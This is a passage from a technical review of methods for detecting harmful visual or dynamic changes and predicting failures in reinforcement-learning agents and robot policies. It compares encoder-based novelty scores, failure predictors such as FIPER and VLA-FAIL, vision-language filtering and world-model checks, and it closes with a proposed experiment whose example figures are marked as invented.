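Two other images show the chicken about to enter the last lane. In the first the lane is clear, and in the second a car is about to hit the chicken. If a collision sends the chicken back to the bottom, as it does at difficulty 1, pressing "up" earns one point in the first image and none in the second, and the chicken starts again at the bottom either way. Ignoring small differences in timing, the distance for this action is 1. One step earlier, "up" earns no point in either image, but the distance for it is already 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

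An encoder can learn to give images codes whose distances from each other match these values. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, one of the 2026 papers that test agents on unseen videos, builds on this idea. A detector could then score a new image by the distance from its code to the nearest code from normal play. With a perfect encoder, black cars would score 0.

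Even a perfect encoder would miss some harmful changes if it received only one image at a time. In a game where a chicken crosses a road, for example, the encoder must give a road with invisible cars the same code as an empty road. That code is common in normal play, so the novelty score stays low even when the chicken is about to be hit.

The rewards and dynamics in training also determine what counts as relevant. Smoke behind a robot arm has no effect on a block-stacking reward, so a perfect encoder would drop it, although an operator would want to know about it. The same applies to the roadside crowd in the survey's driving example if no one in it stepped into the road during training.

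Real encoders are also limited by learning only from the images they receive. In Freeway, the cars in each lane have their own color, so an encoder can find a car by its color just as well as by its shape. If no training image shows the same traffic in a different color, training won't correct a reliance on color. The encoder may then misread black cars, so the designer again has to collect examples of harmless changes in advance.

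In *Deceptive Risk Minimization*, Majumdar tests a related approach by training a network to do its task while keeping its features from raising the conformal martingale, the running score that reacted to new table colors. If the detector sounds an alarm only when this score has grown 100-fold, the chance of any false alarm over a sequence of independent data from an unchanging distribution is at most 1 percent.

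The network learned from 300 demonstrations of the block-and-bowl task, which covered three combinations of table and bowl color. The novelty score computed from its features stayed low when the colors changed. The robot also succeeded with a much greener table than any in training, so the tolerance extended beyond the training colors.

All the tables and bowls, including those in the final test, had a red value of 0. Majumdar warns that a network could learn to ignore changes in blue and green and still react to red. He also points out that features can fool one detector but not another. The detector's low score comes from the training scenes, and the evidence from the new table is only that the robot succeeded, so the experiment doesn't show whether the detector would have raised an alarm there.

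The SMG agent of Zhang and colleagues separates the body from its surroundings, and its description of the body can drop a color completely. When the researchers turned the walker orange, the network still reconstructed it in yellow. Training also penalizes the agent for estimating different future rewards for the original and altered versions of an image. A detector that used SMG's foreground description would probably ignore most recolorings, which would suit this agent because it plays well under them. The detector might also ignore a person who walked into the background. Zhang and colleagues report the agent's scores but not whether a detector would raise an alarm, so neither prediction has been tested.

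### Predicting failure

A change that looks harmless to a person can still make a robot fail. *Where Success Breaks* (2026) describes a robot policy that reached slightly to the side of an object, or to the wrong depth, when the lighting changed. The gripper never closed on the object and the task stalled. A detector that ignored lighting would miss this failure, so some researchers try to predict failures directly.

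The most direct method is to monitor the robot's performance. *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (2021) guarantees a level of performance in the training environments and treats worse results as evidence of change. Suppose the policy is guaranteed to fail in at most 10 percent of episodes. If it then fails in 4 of 10, the chance of seeing that many failures in an unchanged environment is at most about 1.3 percent, and the detector raises an alarm. Black cars that don't affect the agent's performance would not by themselves trigger it. In tests with a grasping robot and a drone that avoids obstacles, a handful of trials was enough to detect a change.

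Like any alarm based on falling rewards, this one goes off only after failures, and it requires some way to recognize them. Waiting for failures is acceptable when they are dropped objects in a warehouse, but not when a drone is flying near people. Other detectors therefore look for warning signs within a single run.

Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, combine two signs of failure in a system called FIPER. One is an unfamiliar observation, measured in the features of the policy's own image encoder. The other is uncertainty about what to do, which the system measures by drawing many possible movement plans for the same image and checking how widely they scatter. It treats plans that fall into a few clear groups, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right, as more certain than plans spread evenly over many directions.

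FIPER raises an alarm only when both signs are high. The FIPER paper compares this rule with one that raises an alarm when either sign is high, using three ways to set the thresholds from successful runs. The table gives averages over five tasks.

| Alarm when | Threshold | Failed runs caught | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| both signs are high | band around the average score | 72% | 16% |
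| both signs are high | constant | 59% | 13% |
| both signs are high | separate limit for each moment | 91% | 35% |
| either sign is high | band around the average score | 98% | 82% |
| either sign is high | constant | 93% | 57% |
| either sign is high | separate limit for each moment | 100% | 95% |

Requiring both signs greatly reduces needless alarms, but even the most cautious setting flagged 13 percent of successful runs and missed 41 percent of failures. The researchers aimed for false alarms in 1 to 10 percent of successful runs, but their mathematical limit covers only runs under normal conditions. The test also included successful runs under changed conditions, which probably explains part of the gap. Those changes affected the size, shape and position of objects, so the results are only indirect evidence about lighting or color.

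FIPER's rule requires both unfamiliar images and an uncertain agent, so it also raises no alarm when an agent is confidently wrong, however unfamiliar the scene. The PPO agent may be confidently wrong among black cars.

In *VLA-FAIL*, Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) made the opposite choice. Their detector raises an alarm when either the Mahalanobis distance in the last layer of a vision-language-action model or the inconsistency between the model's plans is high. A robot controlled by such a model plans a sequence of movements, carries out the first few and then plans again, so each new plan overlaps with the unused part of the old one. The detector measures how far the two plans disagree in the overlap, relative to the robot's speed. A harmless new background should not affect this measure if the policy keeps following the same plan.

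The tests covered two models, X-VLA and π0.5, on LIBERO-Plus, a simulated benchmark that alters robot tasks in many ways. The main measure combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of failures caught, and a perfect score is 1.

| Model | Feature distance | Plan inconsistency | Either sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| π0.5 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Adding feature distance did not improve this score for either model, although for X-VLA the combination gave the best balance between correct and early alarms. The benchmark results are grouped by task rather than by kind of change, so they can't be used to count the alarms caused by harmless lighting or camera changes. Seligmann and colleagues warn that their detector can miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instructions, since neither its features nor its plans look unusual. Computing both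 signs adds about 1 millisecond to a 77-millisecond decision for π0.5.

A test with a black cup is more like the case of the black cars. In *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a real robot had to put the cup, which it had not seen in training, in a box. It succeeded in 30 of 50 runs. The paper's uncertainty score separated failed runs from successful ones with an AUC of 0.862, compared with 0.716 for the scatter measure from FIPER. Every run used the same new cup, so a detector that responded only to the cup's appearance would have scored about 0.5. With only 50 runs, the exact ranking of the methods is uncertain.

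Other researchers train the detector on failures. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, attach a small classifier to a robot model's internal layers and train it on the part of each run just before a failure. The classifier also predicts the kind of failure, which could help an operator choose a response. Their method sets limits on both missed failures and false alarms. On tasks new to the detector, these limits held in at most 86 percent of test runs, compared with at most 21 percent for the other methods. The test changed the task, so it is unclear how well the limits would hold under a change in lighting.

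### Asking a second model whether the change matters

*Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) presents FIDeL, a system that first detects anything unusual and then checks whether it is harmful. FIDeL compares each part of the camera image with recorded demonstrations of the same task. When enough parts look unusual, a vision-language model receives a description of the task, a matching frame from a demonstration, the current frame and a map of the unusual areas, and classifies the anomaly as benign or as a failure.

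Rolland and colleagues labeled benign anomalies, such as a person walking in the background or spare screws on the work surface, separately from failures, such as a spilled cup or a dropped soldering iron. When they counted benign anomalies as normal, the share of normal frames that their detector passed without an alarm fell by 23 percent on a soldering task. With a vision-language model added, the system caught 85.8 percent of failures but passed only 74.8 percent of the other frames. The added model also dismissed a few real failures.

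The vision-language model assesses whether a change matters to the task, but not whether this particular robot can handle it. It would probably classify black cars in Freeway as a benign change, which is correct for the agent that receives binary masks but wrong for the PPO agent that loses points. The vision-language model also has to run after every first-stage alarm, so frequent false alarms would slow the system down.

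### Comparing imagined and actual observations

A world model can be used to check whether events unfold as expected. *Dreaming the Unseen* (Hu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) trains a robot policy together with a world model that uses the same encoder and predicts its next codes. The anomaly score is the squared distance between the predicted code and the code of the actual observation. When the score passes a threshold, the robot stops relying on its camera and acts on the model's predictions. If an object has moved, a separate tracking program finds its new position.

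The encoder receives the robot's position and a point cloud, a set of points in space measured by a depth camera. Recoloring a block would therefore probably not change the score if the depth camera still measured the block's surface correctly. In real tests, the score rose sharply when someone moved an object during a task. The robot succeeded in 83.3 percent of these trials, compared with 3.3 percent for a similar policy with the same tracking but no world model.

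Hu and colleagues also blocked the camera with a hand while the robot stacked blocks or poured tea. The score jumped and triggered the switch to predictions, and the robot finished both tasks, while the policy without a world model failed. They show only example runs of this test and give no success rate. They set the threshold separately for each task, at 0.0002 for stacking, 0.0004 for pouring and 0.0012 for pressing a button, so a new task would need its own value. This makes the false alarm rate on undisturbed runs important, but they don't report it.

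A blocked camera doesn't always hurt a robot's performance. In another test, with ten trials per task, the robot used only its first few observations and then acted entirely on predictions. It pressed the button every time, as it did with a working camera, but its success at stacking blocks fell from 80 to 50 percent. An alarm that halted the robot would have been unnecessary in the button task and more useful in the block task.

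### Measuring alarms and returns together

To find out whether a detector ignores harmless changes, researchers need to record both its alarms and the agent's return, the total reward in an episode. A search found no study that does this on the Distracting Control Suite, and work on the DMControl Generalization Benchmark, such as Zhang and colleagues', reports returns without alarms. *Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard* is the closest match. It reports both for an agent that learns from images, but it tests changes in friction, damping and weight, not visual changes.

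The experiment would be simple to run on the existing suites:

1. Train an agent on plain images and stop its training. Use separate normal episodes to set the detector's threshold so that, for example, 5 percent of them trigger an alarm.
2. For each camera scale from 0 upwards, run the agent from the same set of starting positions and turn on the camera change partway through each episode.
3. Record the return after the change, whether the detector raises an alarm, and the detection delay.
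4. Repeat the test with an agent trained to tolerate camera changes.

The results might look like the invented figures below, which assume a detector with its own world model.

| Camera scale | Return kept, agent trained on plain images | Return kept, tolerant agent | Episodes with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 5% |
| 0.05 | 99% | 100% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 84% | 99% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 96% | 100% |

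At a scale of 0.05, nearly all the alarms are needless for both agents. At 0.2, they are justified for the first agent but mostly needless for the second. A detector that uses the agent's own network might adjust to each agent, and the experiment would test this.

If the detector predicts harm, its scores should be highest in the episodes in which the agent does worst, even within a single camera scale, where every episode has the same amount of change. An AUC near 0.5 within a scale would mean that the detector measures only how much the picture has changed. A rising alarm rate alongside a falling return across scales would not be enough to show that it predicts harm, because a stronger visual change causes both.

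If a walker stumbles after a camera change, its unfamiliar postures alone can raise the detector's score, so researchers should replay the same movements with the original camera and score both versions. They should also include the blind test and a change in dynamics that makes the agent fail. Otherwise, a detector that never raised an alarm would appear excellent at ignoring harmless changes.
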